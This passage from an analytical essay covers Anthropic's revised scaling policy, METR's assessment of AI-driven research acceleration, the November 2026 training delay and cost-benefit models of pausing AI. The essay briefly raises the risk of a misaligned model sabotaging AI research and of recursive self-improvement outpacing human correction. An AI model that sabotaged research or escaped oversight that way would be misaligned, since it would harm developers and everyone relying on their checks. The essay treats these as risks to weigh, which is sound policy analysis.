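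The protection also lapsed for eleven months on contractors' traffic, as The Next Web reported. The policy may well have led Anthropic to build the filters, but it didn't ensure that they covered everyone. Someone the filters stopped could also have tried another company's model, so months of protection at Anthropic don't translate directly into fewer attacks.

The evidence for the policy's effect on other companies is weaker still. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, and someone could check it by asking those companies' recruiters. But Amodei doesn't name the practices or the companies, and he has an obvious stake in the answer.

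Anthropic takes credit for OpenAI's safety framework partly because the framework appeared within months of its own. By the same reasoning, it should also count imitation of its less admirable clauses. In April 2025, six months after Anthropic widened its exception, OpenAI added a clause about lowering safeguards to match a careless rival. The timing is weak evidence of influence in both cases.

### A promise the company could rewrite

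Some of the sharpest critics of version 3.0 had relied on the promise to pause. One recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Ulysses to the mast, and that outsiders should hold it to that. Another believes that people made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for this impression, but says that he always expected a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically, and that he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom.

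A public promise constrains a company somewhat even if the company can change it at any time, because changing it is embarrassing. One critic therefore goes a bit too far in arguing that such a promise doesn't commit the company to anything. Suppose that, if its safeguards fell short, Anthropic would have had a 25% chance of pausing with the promise and a 10% chance without it. Dropping the promise then lowered that chance by 15 percentage points, even though a pause was unlikely either way.

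Williams and Freund reason similarly. They worried less than other critics because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and because the exceptions had always made the promise conditional. They still think something was lost, because an actual pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and could have moved others to act. They don't expect the same reaction to a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead.

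People who took a job at Anthropic because of the promise have a complaint even if dropping it made the world safer, since they were entitled to rely on what the company told them. Breaking the promise may also weaken the company's remaining commitments. Anthropic now offers to match careful competitors, which in a trust dilemma can make rivals more careful, but only if they believe the offer.

The GovAI verdict is mixed, though Williams and Freund became more positive after starting out "rather negative". They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused when necessary, but it would then have fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have given it a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They prefer the third option, which Anthropic chose, of dropping the promise openly and publishing more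 about its risks.

But they have substantial reservations. Anthropic largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Other companies may use its example to justify weakening their own commitments without publishing more in return. If the real problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation than it was in early 2026. They say that whether the change does more good than harm depends on what Anthropic does with it and how other companies react.

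### What counts as dramatic acceleration

The first serious test was the threshold for automated research. The danger is that AI could speed up the development of better AI, which would then speed up development further. This process, called *recursive self-improvement*, would leave people less and less time to notice and fix problems.

Anthropic has changed this threshold repeatedly. The 2025 policy had a warning level for a model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher. If a model reached it, Anthropic had to make a case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Version 3.0 removed that level and kept only a higher level, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. Anthropic revised the wording in April and again in July.

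Under version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the normal rate, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to speed up further.

Progress has to be double the fixed baseline, the fastest sustained rate before AI was helping much, and also double the rate Anthropic would now expect without significant help from AI, which is a counterfactual. Because of the fixed baseline, AI-driven acceleration doesn't count if overall progress is constant or slowing, as the July revision makes clear. The table shows how this works, with a rate of 1 before AI helped:

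| Situation | Rate now | Rate now without AI | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes up for a slowdown | 1 | 0.5 | Not crossed |
| AI doubles progress | 2 | 1 | Crossed, if the trend looks set to speed up |
| More chips double progress | 2 | 1.8 | Not crossed |

AI doubles the rate in the top two rows, so its marginal impact is the same in both. A company in the top row may therefore have handed as much of its research to AI as one in the middle row. The two companies may face a similar risk of a misaligned model sabotaging the work, but only the one in the middle row can cross the threshold.

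Anthropic made this change a week before the cut-off date for its August risk report, so readers might suspect it of moving the threshold to keep its models below it. That suspicion may be unfair, since Anthropic published the reason for the change, and the change kept the company below the threshold for only four months.

### METR looks inside

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had been checking this part of Anthropic's reports since the spring. In its review of the February report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish this. A survey of staff was too small and its questions too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility of AI speeding up research a great deal before it could do all of it. METR accepted the conclusion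 because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report. Its central estimate there was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. A reader of the public version would have thought the threshold was further away than Anthropic did.

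METR then spent eleven weeks at the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff there, interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment apart from free use of the models. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

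These numbers give a rough estimate of AI's marginal impact. If the rate rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, the rate without AI would be about 1.18. AI then makes Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI. This assumes that AI contributed little before October 2025. If it was already helping then, its true impact is larger. On a strict reading of version 3.4, a factor of 1.6 falls short of doubling. With the same 80% share, the factor reaches two only near the top of METR's interval. But the policy also counts progress that Anthropic expects, and Anthropic might well expect more because its models keep getting better at research.

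METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Models can cross the threshold while the risk is still low, because the threshold is a warning about where progress is heading. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic had crossed it by November. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

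Cotra also explains why researchers have to work far more than twice as fast to double overall progress. A model's capability depends on both computing power and algorithms. If computing power grows at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labor, and if the two matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra estimates that labor has to speed up about ten times, while Anthropic's staff informally estimate twelve.

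Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), arguing that it could help other developers speed up. That is an argument about marginal impact, and it may be right, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement.

In early November, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on observations of current models.

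Meeting the threshold didn't oblige Anthropic to pause. Version 3.4 commits it to ambitious security research, thorough records of its AI development, better alignment tests, and risk reports that at least one outside party reviews. It would have to delay only in the two situations described above, and neither would be easy to establish because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would have had to put adequate safeguards in place or invoke its exception and explain itself to the US government. The February rewrite therefore changed what Anthropic was required to do when it met the threshold nine months later.

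### Six weeks

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that a few days before Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety published a statement declaring that the company was not a safe AI lab. The Center's *AI Safety Newsletter* of 24 November led with accusations of recklessness.

The statement's charge concerns absolute risk. Anthropic could be unsafe and still leave the world safer than it would be otherwise, so the charge doesn't refute the argument that Anthropic shouldn't pause alone. It does contradict anyone who treats a scaling policy as proof that the risk is acceptable. Nolan also reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic, and that some of them say it has pushed the whole industry closer to recursive self-improvement. If they are right, Anthropic's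 effect on its rivals counts against it, and leaving the race might be better than the company assumes. To show this, they would need evidence that rivals sped up because of Anthropic, which METR's study of a single company can't provide.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic was slowing down. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (WORLD, 2026) added that the pause would last until Anthropic had better internal systems for flagging harm. But *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from his essay that is about pretraining, the first stage of building a model. Anthropic delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to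 January, to improve its security and the model's alignment.

A pause in releases and a delay in training reduce different risks. Holding back a finished model keeps it from criminals, but Anthropic's researchers could still use it to build the next one, which is how recursive self-improvement would happen. Delaying pretraining postpones the more capable model. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 staff to safety work and will try waiting 14 days before it uses a new model for research on future ones. Amodei wants the law to make every company wait 60 to 90 days. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post thinks these steps also require sacrifices, and that people shouldn't treat the announcement as only a delay.

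Amodei says no incident prompted the decision, and neither of the policy's two situations clearly applied. The company paused even without the promise, which some critics had feared it would not do. But it chose when to stop and for how long, and the old promise was meant to remove that discretion.

The delay also narrows the argument that pausing alone could make the world less safe. Anthropic has just begun a short pause by itself, so it can't believe this of every pause. It has to argue that long pauses do more harm than good, and then say how long is too long. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months in most cases, so six weeks would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it if every American company waited. If only Anthropic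 waits, OpenAI and Google can maintain the American lead, and the delay does little to help an authoritarian state take it.

Karnofsky predicted that a unilateral pause would make Anthropic look deluded and help its competitors raise money and recruit. But ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced the delay. This is weak evidence against him, because Anthropic had just raised $81 billion, other news about the company was circulating, and he had in mind a more serious pause than this six-week delay. If Anthropic extends the delay in January, that will be a better test of his prediction.

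Its main rival, OpenAI, responded the same day with an article by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, according to 爱范儿's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026). They called for companies to agree on safety standards for superintelligence and to limit how far it exceeds human intelligence. 第一财经's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revealed it had paused the training and evaluation of its strongest model in September to work on safety, and said the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

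OpenAI paused in September and was still at the frontier in November, which is some evidence against the view that a company that stops alone loses its place there. The pause is weaker evidence about whether restraint spreads. If competitors didn't know about it, they could neither match it nor take advantage of it. Anthropic's delay is public, so competitors can do either. The first reports name no company that postponed a training run in response, but it is too soon to expect one after only a few days. OpenAI's and Google's training schedules over the winter will be better evidence than their executives' statements so far.

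## Comparing the costs and benefits of AI policies

Anthropic and OpenAI each decided for themselves when to pause and for how long, but a law would set those terms for every company it covers. The people writing it therefore have to forecast what all of those companies would do without it. American agencies have a manual for such forecasts, *Circular A-4*, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in September 2003. The Biden administration replaced it in November 2023, but the 2003 version is in force again because President Trump ordered the Office in January 2025 to revoke the replacement and reinstate the original.

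Under the circular, an agency normally compares a proposed rule with a no-action baseline, which is its best forecast of the world without the rule. This counterfactual can differ a lot from the present because markets change and other laws take effect. If two reasonable forecasts lead to different answers, the agency should consider estimating the rule's costs and benefits against each.

Within each calculation, the agency has to measure costs and benefits against the same baseline forecast. Suppose a rule would require ten companies to test their models, at $1 million each, and six of them would run the tests anyway. The rule adds $4 million in costs and testing at four companies. An opponent who counts $10 million in costs but only the benefits of testing at four companies is using two different baselines, as is a supporter who counts $4 million in costs but the benefits of testing at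 all ten companies.

The version also matters for effects far in the future. Agencies discount these effects at 3% and 7% a year under the 2003 text, but used 2% under the 2023 text. A benefit of $100 in thirty years is worth $41 today at 3%, $13 at 7%, and $55 at 2%.

### Imaginary alternatives

People arguing about pausing AI often break the single-baseline rule on a larger scale. Suppose AI would produce 10 units of benefit a year if it went well, and a catastrophe would do 500 units of harm, including the loss of all later benefits. A two-year pause would cut the chance of catastrophe from 15% to 10%.

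| What the pause is compared with | Apparent value of the pause |
|---|---|
| A future in which AI certainly goes well | −20 |
| Unrestricted development, as if pausing removed all risk | +75 |
| What would probably happen without the pause | +8 |

The critic in the top row counts two full years of benefits as lost to the pause, although there was a 15% chance that nobody would have enjoyed them anyway. The supporter in the middle row counts the whole 15% risk as removed, although a 10% risk remains, and leaves out the delay. The correct calculation is a gain of 25 from the lower risk minus 17 for the expected benefits lost over two years.

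A world without advanced AI has other dangers. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and that technologies other than AI may threaten everyone. A paper quoted in *AI acceleration* adds that technology can also make people safer, as vaccines did with plagues, and that richer societies are willing to spend more on safety. These are good reasons not to assume that the risk without AI is zero, but they don't establish that AI lowers the total risk, which depends on how dangerous AI is.

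### Benefits delayed and benefits lost

A temporary pause delays the benefits of AI, while a permanent ban or a catastrophe destroys them. People who oppose a short pause by listing everything AI might ever achieve are treating delayed benefits as if they were permanently lost.

A delay still has a permanent effect on income. If AI raised economic growth from 2% to 5% a year, a four-month delay would leave incomes about 1% lower at every later date. Someone who died during those four months of a disease that AI would otherwise already have cured would lose the benefit altogether. A pause may also last longer than its supporters intend. In the example above, AI's later benefits are worth at most 500 units, so a 5% chance that the pause became permanent would reduce the expected benefits by up to 25 units, more than the two-year delay itself would.

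However, a pause in building new models could leave existing ones in use. Reed reports an interviewee's view that businesses are so far from fully adopting current models that a pause would not halt economic growth. If that is right, a pause would delay only the additional benefits of the next models.

### A wait of sixty to ninety days

In November 2026, Amodei set out a possible American law. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit it to outside testing and let independent evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, even if the company used it only internally. The law would also limit the speed of AI development by barring a company from using a much more capable model to improve the capabilities of future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days after finishing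 it. An agency could lengthen the wait, but the wait itself would not stop the company from selling the model.

After Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow. That is a good reason for someone outside the company to estimate the effects of the wait. The figures below are invented, and "others" means every developer the law doesn't reach, in America or abroad.

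| | Chance that a covered developer is first | Its risk of catastrophe | Chance that another developer is first | Its risk of catastrophe | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | 80% | 10% | 20% | 12% | 10.4% |
| Wait | 75% | 8% | 25% | 12% | 9% |

The wait lowers the total risk by 1.4 percentage points. Greater care by the covered developers would lower it by 1.6 points if nobody overtook them, and the shift towards less careful developers gives back 0.2. To find the point at which the shift cancels the whole gain, let *q* be the others' chance of being first:

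*8% × (1 − q) + 12% × q = 10.4%, so q = 60%*

The others' chance would have to triple, from 20% to 60%, before the wait stopped reducing risk. This result depends on how dangerous the others' systems are. If those systems carried a 30% risk, the total risk without the wait would be 14%, and the wait would stop reducing risk once the others' chance passed about 27%.

The 8% and the 25% are also guesses about how companies will react. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that choose between speed and safety, and finds that when the market is large enough, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A rule that slows such firms down could benefit them as well as everyone else.

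Lifland estimates that requiring six generations of models to wait 60 to 90 days each would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by only about 3.5 to 5 months, rather than the full 12 to 18, because companies would continue their research with older models in the meantime. The estimate is a median from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, and it generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. In the same forecasting model, Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining pushes dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days. The number of days in a rule is therefore a poor measure of both its drawbacks and its benefits.

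If a four-month delay cuts the risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone by 1.4 percentage points, it prevents 112 million expected deaths. About 20 million people will die of all causes during those four months. So even if AI would have ended all death on the day it arrived, the delay prevents over five times as many deaths as it causes. At that rate, a 21-month delay would still be worthwhile for the same reduction in risk. If AI would have prevented only a tenth of deaths, the four-month delay would cause about two million deaths.

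The result is much more sensitive to how much waiting reduces risk. If waiting cut the covered developers' risk only from 10% to 9.5%, the total risk would fall by less than 0.3 percentage points. That would mean 22 million fewer expected deaths, barely more than the harm from waiting under the extreme assumption.

Nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces this kind of risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) studies what a regulator can promise without that measurement, including a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a deadline that keeps development from falling too far behind a rival. In Gan's scenario, the most capable model starts with 57 times the risk the ceiling allows, so researchers have to halve the risk 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if all the company's computing power goes to safety, so the work takes at least 17 months.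 The deadline allows 30 months for development, so both promises look possible. But if safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan supposes, no policy could keep both.

Gan also calculates what customers would lose. One policy first puts all computing into safety research and later repeats the normal path of development, using the growing supply of chips to do both. If research is only just productive enough for this policy to keep both promises, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. The 75% comes from a worked example by forecasters, so the 67-point difference is not a finding about the real world. The calculation is useful because it shows that a regulator who learned more about safety research could protect people with a smaller loss to customers. At the productivity Gan supposes,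 that loss could be as low as 4.1% under a policy of this type.

Gan separates the risk of building a stronger model from the risk of keeping the current one in use. Waiting postpones the stronger model, but each extra month of using the current one adds another chance of harm. A simple table of costs and benefits leaves out this added risk.

### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones has asked how much of this danger people should accept in return for economic growth. In the simplest version of the model in Jones (2023), in *The AI Dilemma*, a planner switches AI on for some number of years and then off for good. While it is on, incomes grow by 10% a year and there is a 1% annual chance that everyone dies. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, explains that once AI is off there is no growth at all. The planner should leave it on as long as

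*annual growth ÷ annual risk > value of a year of life ÷ value of a year's consumption*

The left side is 10. The right side starts at about 6 and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and gain less from another dollar. How fast it rises depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being (log utility), the right side reaches 10 after forty years, when incomes are 55 times as high and the cumulative chance of extinction is one in three. Miotti (2026) circulated that result in June, when Jones was about to join Anthropic.

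Economists also use a more cautious assumption, that money can raise well-being only up to a ceiling. Under this assumption, the planner switches AI off after about four and a half years, when incomes have risen by 57% and the accumulated risk is 4%. On these numbers, even unlimited wealth would justify a one-off risk of at most one in seven. Quoting the one-in-three figure as Jones's recommendation leaves out this more cautious case.

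The model also unrealistically assumes that without AI there is neither growth nor danger. If the economy would grow by 2% a year without AI, then AI adds eight percentage points of growth rather than ten. The left side falls to 8, and even the planner with log utility stops within 20 years, at a total risk of no more than 18%. Houlden's extension includes growth without AI and the safety gained by pausing. By contrast, as Bostrom notes, people in Jones's model accept far more risk if AI also lowers death rates, because they are then risking lives to save lives rather than to gain goods.

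*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses the value that American policymakers place on a life, around $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of its output to address a risk of death of roughly 0.3%. In Jones's model, the best level of spending on AI risk averages over 8% of GDP, though it is zero in some cases. Stanford GSB (2026) quotes him as saying that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

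The $100,000 is the value of removing one percentage point of risk, so a programme that addresses a 1% risk but removes only a tenth of it is worth $10,000 per person rather than $100,000. At the same rate, the 1.4-point reduction from the waiting period would be worth $140,000 to each American. If AI would have doubled everyone's income immediately, four months of delay would cost less than $34,000. But agencies usually apply the $10 million figure to small risks for a few people, and it is uncertain whether the figure still makes sense when everyone might die at once.

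Society would lose even less from delay if growth is slow to arrive. In *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of a journal essay, Jones (2026) argues that tasks only people can do will hold back the economy like weak links in a chain, so a large acceleration may take decades. Jones finished the essay before Anthropic approached him and has been a paid Anthropic employee since 30 June 2026.

### Superintelligence as surgery

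Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. He considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful superintelligence could keep everybody's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it lengthens the average life when

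*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

This is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. If AI would add only 20 years to the average life, the threshold falls to 33%.

The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching. It doesn't apply to a choice between launching now and launching in four months, which Bostrom analyses separately. In that analysis, people continue to die during the wait, but researchers also make AI safer, which saves lives. Suppose the risk starts at 50%. On his basic assumptions, if research cut it by 10% of its current level each year, the best wait would be about nine years. If research halved it every year, about four years would be enough. If research cut it by only 1% a year, waiting would reduce the risk so little that people should launch immediately. Across the cases he considers, the best delay is typically under ten years. For many of them, he recommends that developers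 move quickly to AGI and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully, since researchers would learn most from studying the real system.

However, Bostrom's basic model makes short waits look worse than they are, because it overstates the deaths during them about threefold. It gives people an average of 40 more years by assuming that one in forty dies each year, or about 200 million people, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. The error shrinks over longer delays as the people now alive grow old. To break even, a four-month wait has to lower the risk of catastrophe by about 0.8 percentage points at the model's death rate, but only about 0.25 points at the actual rate. The wait in the example lowers it by 1.4 points, which is more than enough at either rate.

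Other critics reject the premise that only existing people count. Bostrom doesn't claim that this premise is the whole of ethics, and notes that his 2003 work found that very long delays could be best if future generations count too. In the LessWrong comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader objected that people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom agreed, but replied that people want happy lives for their parents too, which favours going faster. Another commenter said that the premise "obviously shouldn't be the basis of societal decision-making". Bostrom answered that voters and governments usually take an even narrower view, since they care relatively little about foreigners or people in the distant future. This is a fair description of how governments behave, but it doesn't show that they are right to do so.

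Häggström, who is 58 and would gain from an early cure for ageing, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom acknowledges that the best date for superintelligence differs between people. The old and the ill should want it sooner than the young and healthy, so averaging over everyone hides a conflict between them.

The model also has only one decision-maker, so it is about what humanity should do if it could choose together. A company can't use it to justify its own launch date without adding assumptions about what its competitors would do.

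### What a disclosure law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. But according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, Amodei pointed out in 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published such policies, although no federal law required it. If we take 2025 as the baseline, the law seems to add little for those three companies beyond the risk of a fine.

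The right baseline for a disclosure law is what companies would do in later years without it. Suppose each company has a 10% chance each year of ending its voluntary disclosures for good. The chance that it has stopped is 10% after one year and 41% after five. Over five years, the law adds an average of about 1.3 years of disclosure per company, most of it in the later years. Because the law sets a minimum, its value grows as voluntary commitments weaken. The added cost of complying grows too, because a company that would have written the framework anyway spends little extra to comply.

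SB 53 also imposes duties that publishing a framework alone did not. Developers have to report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and they may not punish employees who warn about catastrophic dangers. A large developer can still weaken its framework, but it has to publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

The obligation to follow the framework could backfire, because a company that must keep its published promises has a reason to promise less. Less than eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, although Karnofsky gave other reasons and the timing proves little. The law doesn't set a maximum level of risk, and it caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company that has just raised $81 billion. The law makes companies' conduct easier to see, so its effect on safety depends on what regulators,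 customers and courts do with the information.

Amodei wrote in June 2026 that transparency laws and similar measures were "not enough", but that they kept options open and prepared for a faster reaction later. His November plan would add a federal law to these measures. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as wanting it to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. This matters because if a federal law replaced SB 53, the federal law's marginal impact would be the difference between the two, and any Californian protection it removed would count against it.

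### "China will do it anyway"

The most common objection to American AI rules is *displacement*, which means that when one developer or country holds back or is regulated, activity moves to others. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) complain that talk of a race with China has replaced ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He may be right, but he gives no estimate of either risk.

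China will almost certainly go on building AI whatever America does, so the waiting period should be judged by how much it would raise the chance that China or another developer outside the rule gets there first. The AI Futures Project, whose estimates Gan uses, thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped completely. A delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use up roughly a third of that time. The example's rise from 20% to 25% may therefore be too small, but the wait alone seems unlikely to raise the chance to 60%.

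As tilmanr and Schaeffer argued, Chinese progress also depends partly on American progress. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. It disclosed little about its methods, but Arbel and Tokson argue that competitors learned from o1's success which approach to pursue. DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach, four months later. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. The o1 episode doesn't prove that Chinese developers would slow down if American ones did. DeepSeek may already have been working on reasoning models, and Arbel and Tokson themselves think o1 shifted the competition to algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could innovate for themselves.

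*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader and a follower, with the follower closing about a tenth of the gap each month as knowledge spreads. If both race, the probability of catastrophe is 80%. If the leader alone pauses at the best moment and works on safety, the probability falls to 29%, and the leader has twelve months before the follower overtakes it. If both pause for 24 months, it falls to 6.7%. With a slower approach to the most advanced AI, the three probabilities are 87%, 49% and 26%. These percentages depend heavily on the assumptions, but in both versions a pause by the leader alone reduces the risk even though the follower keeps building. An agreement reduces it further but becomes harder to rely on over time. In the main version, after two years of compliance, the follower would need under six months to catch up instead of twelve.

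The objection is much stronger against a long pause. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead, so he believes an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei places more emphasis on what America can do by itself, including tighter controls on chip exports. Such controls could offset displacement. If they held the others' chance of being first at 20% during the waiting period, the total risk in the example would be 8.8% instead of 9%.

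The comparison also depends on why a Chinese lead would be bad. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities a lead would cover, how long it would last and how a slightly better model would produce military domination. Someone who fears Chinese power rather than Chinese accidents should count the harm from that power separately, with its own probability. Raising the 12% risk of catastrophe instead would make their assumption about Chinese power hard to check.

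What China does may also depend on diplomacy. Amodei welcomed the incident hotline that the White House arranged with China in September 2026. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026) reported that no written statement from the talks included this.

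None of these steps requires either country to train models more slowly, so they barely change the forecast for the next few months. But they make it harder to assume that China's conduct over several years is fixed. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would restrain AI development considerably, even though this would delay the benefits, and that the hard question is whether countries can do this in practice. An offer to let inspectors into Chinese and American data centres would be much better evidence on that question than another statement about guardrails.
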